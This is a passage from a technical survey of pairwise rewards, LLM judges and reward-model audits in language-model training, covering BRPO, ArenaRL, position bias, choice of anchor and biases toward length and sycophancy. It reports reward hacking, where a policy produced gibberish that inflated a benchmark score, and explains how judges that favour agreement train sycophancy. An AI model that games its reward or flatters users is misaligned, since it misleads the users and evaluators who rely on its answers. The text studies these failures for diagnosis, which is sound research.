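The time needed to compute rewards depends on the hardware. Wang and colleagues ran many comparisons in parallel on four dedicated GPUs. With four groups of eight images at each step, comparing all pairs took 7 seconds and scoring each image separately took 3 seconds. With groups of 16, the times were 22 and 5 seconds. Long documents and records of an AI agent's work take much longer to judge.

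**One random opponent.** *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of comparisons to G − 1, or seven for a group of eight. Its algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, and training uses these values without standardizing them. Averaged over all possible opponents, these rewards rank answers the same way as comparing every pair. In a single group, though, the signal is crude because a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

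The algorithm also discards groups in which almost all the answers beat the opponent or almost all lose to it. This avoids wasting updates on an unusually weak or strong opponent. But with eight answers, a consistent judge and the threshold that Jia and colleagues used, it discards every group in which the opponent is the best or second-best answer. In the remaining groups, the top two answers always get the same reward, so training never teaches the model to prefer one to the other.

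Jia and colleagues used BRPO to train Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, on creative writing in Chinese. The judge wrote a critique of each pair of answers before scoring both. It was less accurate than their ordinary reward model, agreeing with human preferences on 57.5% of pairs in one test set, compared with 64.7%. But training with the judge produced a better policy, which scored 3.84 on the company's own writing test, while the policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored 2.83. The latter policy also wrote much longer explanations of why its answer met the request, with an average length of 417, compared with 58.

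The order was reversed on WritingBench, a public benchmark, where the policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored 8.87 and the BRPO policy scored 8.29. The researchers had seen the first policy's answers degenerate into gibberish, and they conclude that reward hacking inflated its score. The benchmark and the reward model seem to have shared a weakness, which the researchers discovered only because they had a different evaluator and read the answers.

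Jia and colleagues trained that other evaluator on human preferences for their own test prompts, so it would reproduce any bias their annotators shared. They also asked people to compare two policies that both started from a fine-tuned model. Across 166 prompts, people preferred the BRPO policy 28 times and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 18 times, with 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five.

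The experiment can't show why BRPO did better, because the judge, the form of the reward and the training algorithm all changed together.

**A seeded tournament.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, organized the comparisons as a tournament. They trained Qwen3-8B as an agent that plans trips using tools such as map searches and train timetables. For each request, the method works as follows:

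1. The model writes one plan by always choosing the likeliest next word, and writes the others with some randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the other plans with the first one. This takes G − 1 comparisons and gives a provisional ranking.
3. The plans enter a knockout tournament, with the highest-ranked facing the lowest-ranked. This takes another G − 1 comparisons.
4. The final ranking depends on how far each plan advanced, with average scores breaking ties. The reward falls in equal steps from 1 for the top plan to 0 for the bottom one.

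The provisional ranking makes two of the best plans less likely to meet in the first round. Zhang and colleagues compared this tournament with several alternatives, using groups of eight. They measured win rates against plans that leading commercial models wrote for 250 test requests.

| Scheme | Comparisons | Calls in both orders | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
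| One group member as the only opponent | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament scored within 0.4 points of comparing all pairs and used half the computation. But with 250 requests, the standard error of a win rate near 32% is about 3 points, before accounting for differences between training runs. The evidence for a large improvement over the starting model is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the better schemes.

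With groups of 16, the seeded tournament reached a win rate of 41.8%, while GRPO with single scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than the starting model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise. When the judge scored the same plans repeatedly, each plan's score varied about as much as scores differed within the group, so GRPO was partly amplifying random variation. The lack of improvement looks like a failure of optimization.

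The tournament judge could read each agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas the judge that scored plans individually saw only the final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of comparing plans from the benefit of knowing more about them.

Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators. The other evaluator was Claude 4 Sonnet, from a different company. The AI evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. A second evaluator helps to detect preferences peculiar to Qwen3-Max, but not those the two models share. For example, both might favor a confident itinerary that ignores opening hours.

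Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compared new answers with a fixed opponent instead of with each other. For each prompt, they stored one answer from the starting model and rewarded each new answer by its estimated probability of beating the stored one. Judging each pair in both orders takes 16 calls for eight new answers. The reward is based on the judge's probability of answering "yes" or "no", so it can take more than two values even with a single opponent.

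PPO's critic then has to predict whether a new answer will beat a stored answer that the policy doesn't receive. Xu and colleagues got better results by including the stored answer in the critic's input. This version scored 39.5 on a reasoning test, compared with 36.8 for one whose critic received only the prompt and the new answer. The lower-scoring version also used a less accurate substitute for the pairwise judge to train its critic, which may account for part of the difference.

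The quality of the opponent also mattered. The researchers sampled several answers per prompt and used an ordinary reward model to choose which one to store as the opponent. The average test score was 39.2 with a single random sample, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. A weak opponent loses too easily to provide much information, as the theory suggests. With very large samples, the reward model may have picked answers that exploited its errors.

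Choosing the *worst* of five samples gave 40.1, slightly better than using a single random sample. Xu and colleagues suggest that consistency also matters, because the same reward can mean different things when opponents vary in quality from prompt to prompt.

In the main experiment, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average score on internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. Results were mixed on the public benchmarks with checkable answers, where a judge's bias toward confident or polished prose can't inflate scores. They rose from 52.1 to 55.1 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and from 82.5 to 82.9 on MATH, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on LiveCodeBench (programming). These benchmarks provide little evidence about sycophancy or style. The pairwise judge was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model on the company's own preference data (69.5% against 65.8%),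 so the gains may come from a better judge rather than a better form of reward.

### Using comparisons to train a scorer instead

Developers can also make the comparisons while training the judge, then have it score answers one at a time. *IRPM* does this with a judge that writes a critique of each answer before scoring it.

For each pair in the training data, the judge writes several critiques of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, each with a score. The reward for a critique of the preferred answer is the share of the rejected answer's scores that are lower than its own. Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8 and 6, and the rejected answer gets 7 and 5. The critique that gave 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both 7 and 5, while the critique that gave 6 gets 0.5. The rule is reversed for the rejected answer, so the critique that gave 5 gets 1 and the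 one that gave 7 gets 0.5. GRPO then makes critiques with higher rewards more likely. Another version replaces each win (1) or loss (0) with σ of the difference in scores, so that the average reward estimates a Bradley-Terry win probability.

This is also a win-probability reward, but it trains the judge instead of the policy. The trained judge needs only eight calls to score eight answers, and an answer's score doesn't depend on the others in the group. Under all-pairs comparison, an answer's reward can fall because the policy happened to write better alternatives in the same group.

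The researchers trained single-answer scorers on about 21,000 human comparisons. These scorers beat earlier critique-writing scorers by an average of 2.8% across three benchmarks and came close to the best pairwise judges. The researchers also report that policies trained with their scorer outperformed policies trained with pairwise judges, at much lower cost. This seriously challenges pairwise rewards because it suggests that much of their advantage may come from judges that reason before deciding, which single-answer scorers can also do.

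*IRPM* also notes that nobody had measured how much accuracy BRPO loses by using a single opponent. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where using one opponent instead of all pairs lowered the win rate from 32.9% to 27.8%. But their opponent was the model's most likely answer instead of a random one, and they ranked the other answers by graded scores.

Like any single-answer scorer, though, a judge trained this way can't represent a cycle or change its ranking when the mix of opponents changes.

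## Measurement studies: which opponents give reliable comparisons

Public leaderboards for language models often rank by win probability. Standard AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks models by their average win rate. This is r_μ with one model supplying every opponent, averaged over several hundred prompts. Researchers who study such leaderboards keep the judge fixed and change the opponent or the order in which the judge reads the two answers. This directly tests how each choice affects a win-probability reward, without training a policy.

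### The order of the answers

Many AI judges favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and accuracy figures can hide this *position bias*. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose between pairs of edited images shown in both orders. The model agreed with the benchmark's labels on 51.3% of pairs in one order and 51.5% in the other, but reversing the order changed which image it chose on 54.7% of pairs.

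These figures are compatible because a judge that changes its choice when the images are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. The figures imply that the model was right in both orders on about 24% of pairs, wrong in both on 21%, right only in the first order on 27%, and right only in the second on 27%. Its accuracy in each order is therefore 24% plus 27%, or 51%. A judge that always picked the first image would contradict itself on every pair and still score about 50% in each order, as long as the better image came first half the time.

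A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, changed its choice on 25.5% of pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B on 44.1%. By the same arithmetic, both were right on about 71% of the pairs where they kept the same choice. The larger model's higher overall accuracy (65.8% against 62.0%) seems to come mostly from keeping the same choice more often.

The favored position depends on the judge and on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared similar-length summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times on 52% of pairs when the article came first,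 but mostly leaned towards the second when the article came last. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the second summary both times on 794 of them and the first both times on only one.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and average the two probabilities. Suppose an answer leads its opponent by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and coming first adds 2 points. The answer wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. Without the bias it would win 73% of the time. Averaging gives the right winner but understates the lead, so a strongly biased judge gives a weaker signal even after averaging.

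Calling the model once in a random order takes half the compute of averaging both orders and has the same expected result, with more noise. Developers who compare an answer with several opponents could instead put it first against half of them and second against the rest. This would cancel most of the order bias without extra calls if the bias is about equally strong against each opponent.

Judges can also become more consistent by declining to choose. Zarei and colleagues had judges assess summaries on four criteria. Letting them declare ties and having them write an analysis first reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Ties are better than verdicts based on position, but a policy can learn little from them.

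### How often judges' preferences form cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for intransitive preferences on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For each prompt, they had a judge compare all three pairs of answers from three models at a time. They measured the judge's preference by the probability it gave to each answer's label, averaged over both answer orders with two calls per order. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie.

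Three comparisons with three possible outcomes each can produce 27 patterns. Of these, 14 don't fit any ranking, but only two are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

By this broad definition, GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was intransitive on 21% to 23%. Without the tie rule, only true cycles count, and the rates fell to 0.25% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rate therefore came almost entirely from near-ties. Its position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders left most of its preferences close to 50%.

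Xu and colleagues also used a graded measure. They predicted each win rate from the other two with the Bradley-Terry formula and recorded how far off the prediction was. The error was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo. But this measure tests the Bradley-Terry model, and preferences can fail the test without forming a cycle, as those in the running example do.

Position bias accounts for most of the cycles too. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three similar models, it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of its 23 cycles came from those prompts. Zarei and colleagues found a similar pattern with summaries. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, at most 1.7% of the triples formed a cycle. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples met this condition, and they may be the easier ones.

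A third study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), allows a similar check. It collected six answers to each of 650 questions, had judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders, and counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking. When the answers were close in quality, the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.08. The judge contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs, so making the two orders agree would take 3.75 changes. That leaves only 0.33 for every other kind of inconsistency, although this may undercount cycles because the ranking can place the answers in a contradictory pair in either order.

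Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding raised the number of prompts on which it was consistent across answer orders from 217 to 301, but also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found more intransitivity with reasoning, even though accuracy improved. This may be because reasoning makes each verdict nearly certain, so two contradictory verdicts average to almost exactly 50% and tiny differences decide the winner.

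These results weaken the case for self-play as a way to handle cycles, at least when the judge is an AI model. They provide little evidence about cycles among human raters, who can disagree because they want different things.

### How far the baseline moves a ranking

Rankings can depend on the opponent even without cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in all 190 pairs, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. After averaging over prompts and both answer orders, they found no cycles among the models. But when they ranked the models using each one in turn as the baseline, only 20% kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a pair of rankings.

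Xu and colleagues attribute this instability to intransitive preferences, but it could have other causes. Changing the opponent can reverse the order of two win rates even if the Bradley-Terry model holds for every answer, as Munos and colleagues' example of a policy with uneven answers showed. Models of nearly equal quality can also swap ranks by chance when the benchmark has only 805 prompts.

Their remedy is a round robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. When both methods adjusted for answer length, the fixed baseline ordered 17 of the 190 pairs of models differently from the human ranking, and the round robin ordered 13 differently (Kendall correlations of 82.1% and 86.3%). Adjusting for length had a larger effect, since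 without it the fixed baseline differed from the human ranking on 35 pairs.

A Bradley-Terry fit to a full round robin ranks models by their average win rate against the pool (the Borda theorem). Averaging over many opponents makes the ranking less sensitive to any one of them, but it still depends on the pool, and adding several versions of the same model could change it. A full round robin also requires many comparisons. Xu and colleagues matched each new model against a few opponents of similar strength, about 5 instead of 19 on a leaderboard of 20, and got nearly the same agreement with human rankings.

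### Why the strongest model makes a poor anchor

When a leaderboard uses only one opponent, or *anchor*, developers often choose a very strong model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with 22 models, five open-weight judges and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult requests and creative writing. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. These comparisons showed what ranking each model would have produced as the only anchor.

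Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. The share of pairs that the rankings order differently is (1 − τ)/2. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor produced a ranking with a τ of 0.957 against the ranking from the judge's own round robin. Using OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, gave 0.818. Of the 231 pairs, 5 were therefore out of order with Gemma and 21 with o3.

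Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor to 0.324 with o3. That is a gap of 0.26, though a summary in the same paper reports 0.19. For all five judges, o3 was the worst anchor by both standards.

The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was a poor anchor when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge but better than average for two other judges. In a smaller test on AlpacaEval, though, Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, gave by far the worst agreement with the round robin, at 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the best anchors.

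Depending on the judge, switching from the worst anchor to the best raised agreement with people by 0.18 to 0.31. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when every pair was compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. This comparison somewhat favors the anchor, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

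The saturation described earlier explains this. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compared. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a prompt, about 2p(1 − p) of the pairs contain one model that beats the anchor and one that loses to it. That is half of the pairs when p is 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.1.

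Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* for two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor, counting a clear win as different from a slight one. On average, 61% of prompts were informative with o3 Mini as the anchor and 45% with o3. The table shows how many prompts a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The win rate is calculated only on informative prompts.

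| Better model's win rate | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are therefore too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably with either anchor. Using the size of each win as well as its direction reduces the number of prompts needed, but only to about 930 with a typical anchor.

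A good anchor is about average among the models being ranked, so it has to change as they improve. A small test can be enough to find one. With 10 prompts and at least three models, estimates of each anchor's informativeness had a correlation above 0.86 with the results from the full benchmark.

### From ranking models to rewarding answers

The advice about saturation also applies to training, since a policy can become too strong for a fixed opponent to give useful comparisons, just as systems on a leaderboard can become too strong for its anchor. The reliability of model rankings carries over to training much less well. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five AI judges with human votes on answers from nine systems. Agreement on individual comparisons was weak, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet two of the judges each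 ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems the same way as the human ranking.

Averaging over prompts lets a judge that often errs on single prompts rank two models reliably. Suppose one model gives the better answer on 70% of prompts, and the judge identifies the better answer 60% of the time. The better model then wins 54% of comparisons. Over 750 prompts the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the judge ranks the two models correctly almost 99% of the time.

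Training tolerates random errors for the same reason, but systematic errors are more dangerous in training than in a ranking. If two models endorse users' false beliefs equally often, a judge that favors agreement helps both equally and may still rank them correctly. But when a policy writes several answers to one prompt, some will correct the user and others will agree, and the same judge will reward the ones that agree, which teaches the policy sycophancy.

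Answers from one policy are also harder to tell apart than answers from different models. Feng and colleagues tested this with one set of answers from six models and another from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, to imitate reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory judgments when the order of the answers changed on 7.2% of pairs in the first set and 25.0% in the second. For GPT-5-Chat, the share rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. Human inconsistency rose from 14.5% to 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary disagreement. Having judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair reduced contradictions by 16%.

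An anchor of average quality across a benchmark can still be a bad opponent on a particular prompt. Its answer there may be excellent or useless, so that all the policy's answers lose or all of them win. A leaderboard can make up for such a prompt with hundreds of others. But in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all get the same reward, unless the developer adds opponents of different quality.

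## Audits of preference data and of the reward models trained on it

An audit can ask three things about a feature such as length or flattery:

- Do raters choose answers that have it?
- Does the reward model favor it more than raters do?
- Did the preference data cause the model to favor it?

Existing comparisons show what raters chose, but the two answers rarely differ in only one feature. A longer answer, for example, often contains more information. Researchers can instead edit an answer to change little besides one feature, though the result may be unlike anything a model would normally write. Neither method shows where a reward model's bias came from. To find that out, researchers have to change the data and retrain, or keep the data and change something else.

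### Agreement with the user

The first large audit of whether raters reward agreement came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early comparison data, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ got a value of 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

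P(A ≻ B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each coefficient α estimates the effect of one feature when the other 22 stay the same. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. A six-point effect is modest, but at τ = 0.1 a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to a 56% win rate multiplies an answer's odds by eleven.

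The regression can't adjust for qualities that GPT-4 didn't label. It also treats agreement with a true belief the same as agreement with a false one, although an answer that agrees with a true belief may win because the answer is correct.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dealt with the second problem by also classifying the user's claim, using categories such as valid, invalid and contested. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). They audited HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

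| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. Agreeing with these claims was the right response, so the gap isn't necessarily a bias. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

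Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This seems right for Community Alignment and mostly right for HH-RLHF, but it fits Chatbot Arena much less well. There, the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. Arena may differ because its voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may be voting on answers that correct their own claims. HH-RLHF instead used crowdworkers who played the part of the user.

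These gaps also don't adjust for other features, unlike the regression, so the more agreeable answers may have won partly because they were longer or better written.

Sharma and colleagues also compared false agreement with correction, using 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used in training Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

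The test favored the false answers, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to a related preference model. The crowdworkers also had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Their mistakes show that a good false argument can persuade raters, which is a different problem from raters liking answers that agree with their own views.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer won in three preference datasets, and how strongly the scores of a reward model trained on each one correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt. They also retrained each model on data balanced by discarding pairs until longer answers won about as often as they lost at each size of length difference.

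| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Automatic | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Such a mild preference in the labels can produce correlations this strong because a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. If only length influenced raters, and only slightly, a perfectly accurate reward model's scores would still track length exactly.

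Retraining on balanced data removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, which suggests that the imbalance in the labels had caused it. It also reduced the WebGPT model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so either the original model had learned little apart from length or the retrained one needed the discarded pairs.

Balancing lengths made almost no difference on RLCD. The dataset's creators used different prompts to generate the winners and losers, for instance asking for unhelpful output to get a loser, so no rater chose between the answers. The winners may have contained kinds of detail that also make an answer longer, and balancing lengths wouldn't stop a model from rewarding that detail.

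Singhal and colleagues also tried a different change to the data. They added pairs in which an answer to the right prompt, even a rejected one, was labelled better than a preferred answer to another prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

Later methods try to subtract the effect of length from the scores after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested one of these methods on five reward models. With all the prompts of AlpacaEval pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models then tended to give longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Only the correlation within prompts matters for training, since a constant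 added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out.

### Answer pairs that differ in one feature

To find out whether reward models favor a feature more than people do, both have to judge the same pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, arranged this for five features:

- **Length:** extra words that add little.
- **Structure:** lists instead of prose.
- **Jargon:** technical terms that the question doesn't call for.
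- **Sycophancy:** validating the user's opinion.
- **Vagueness:** many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and ignored the original. Rewriting tends to change a text in other ways too, such as polishing it, and this procedure exposes both versions to those changes.

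The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they mostly used research questions about language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was testing.

The table shows how often people and four reward models chose the version with the added feature. All four models were trained on Skywork, a popular dataset of about 77,000 comparisons.

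| Added feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat below people | About 50% |

The reward models therefore overrated padding, vagueness and jargon relative to human judgments, but not lists or flattery. They scored the plainer version above the one with jargon slightly more than half the time, but people preferred the plainer version far more often. The models favored lists about as much as people did, which doesn't show that lists make answers better.

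Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) as pairwise judges. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces a reward model with a pairwise judge to compute win probabilities directly could therefore end up with a reward that favors sycophancy more than the reward model did.

Some of that difference may come from how the study counts choices. If 52% of people preferred the flattering answer in every pair, a model that predicted this split exactly and always picked the likelier winner would choose flattery 100% of the time. This can't explain the results for length and jargon, because people mostly rejected the longer and jargon-heavy answers, and an accurate model would have rejected them even more consistently.

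The study's other measure, *miscalibration*, is the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority disagree. It averaged 39.4% for the reward models, but much of this could be noise in the human verdicts. In the paper's scoring, a 3–0 vote counts as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, which gives human agreement rates of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. These rates imply that only about 16% and 22% of the pairs got a unanimous verdict, while three people flipping coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. For these two features, a new panel would often have reached a different verdict on the same pair, and no model could have matched the majority closely. The overall rates in the table are more reliable because they average over all the pairs.

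### What the Skywork data can explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of Skywork's training pairs. An answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair with a list format, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon. They describe these as human choices, although Skywork pools several datasets and some of its labels come from AI models.

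Answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost in the training data, but people chose them only 20.9% of the time in the edited pairs. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also come from a more capable model or contain more expert detail. GPT-4o's edits added the terms without the expertise. A reward model trained on ordinary data cannot easily separate the effect of jargon from the effects of these other qualities, so it plausibly learned to reward jargon somewhat.

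The training labels don't explain the reward models' preference for longer answers as clearly. Length had about the same correlation with those labels as with people's choices in the edited pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version.

In the edited pairs, the longer answers were deliberately padded, but in real use longer answers often contain more information. The test therefore shows that reward models penalize padding less than people do, but not that they overvalue length in the answers a policy would write.

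### Retraining on edited answers

*Counterfactual data augmentation* uses edited answers to correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs, in which the preferred answer was labeled better than the edited one. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

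| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

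On average, the gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and it may have become slightly worse for structure and sycophancy.

The design of the new pairs helps explain this. The preferred answer was already better before GPT-4o edited the rejected one, so the pairs teach a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That helps when the model had overvalued the feature, as with jargon. The models hadn't favored lists or flattery more than people did, so a penalty moved them further from people's choices.

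The test may also overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test pairs, using similar instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognize its edits.

Auditors can also search for biases without a prepared list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and checks them against edited answers. From 50 pairs, the method identified six suspicious patterns, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining on data that targeted these patterns improved three reward models on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their general accuracy.

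A better score on such a test doesn't prove that the fix will work in training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The trained policy may write answers unlike those in the set, and which answers it writes depends partly on the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues also survey 30 published works on reducing such biases and find that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

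Penalizing one feature is more likely to shift another when the two occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users thought the poster had behaved badly. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could reward flattery. In their own training run, a length penalty instead made the policy overconfident.

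### The base model's contribution

A direct way to test whether labels cause a bias is to change them and retrain. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva et al. (2026) automatically extracted the features that predict choices in preference datasets and found that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance, which shows that the votes were part of the cause of this bias.

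The opposite test uses the same preference data but changes the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied which of the language model's biases remain in the reward model. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", and with *communion*, such as "love" and "family".

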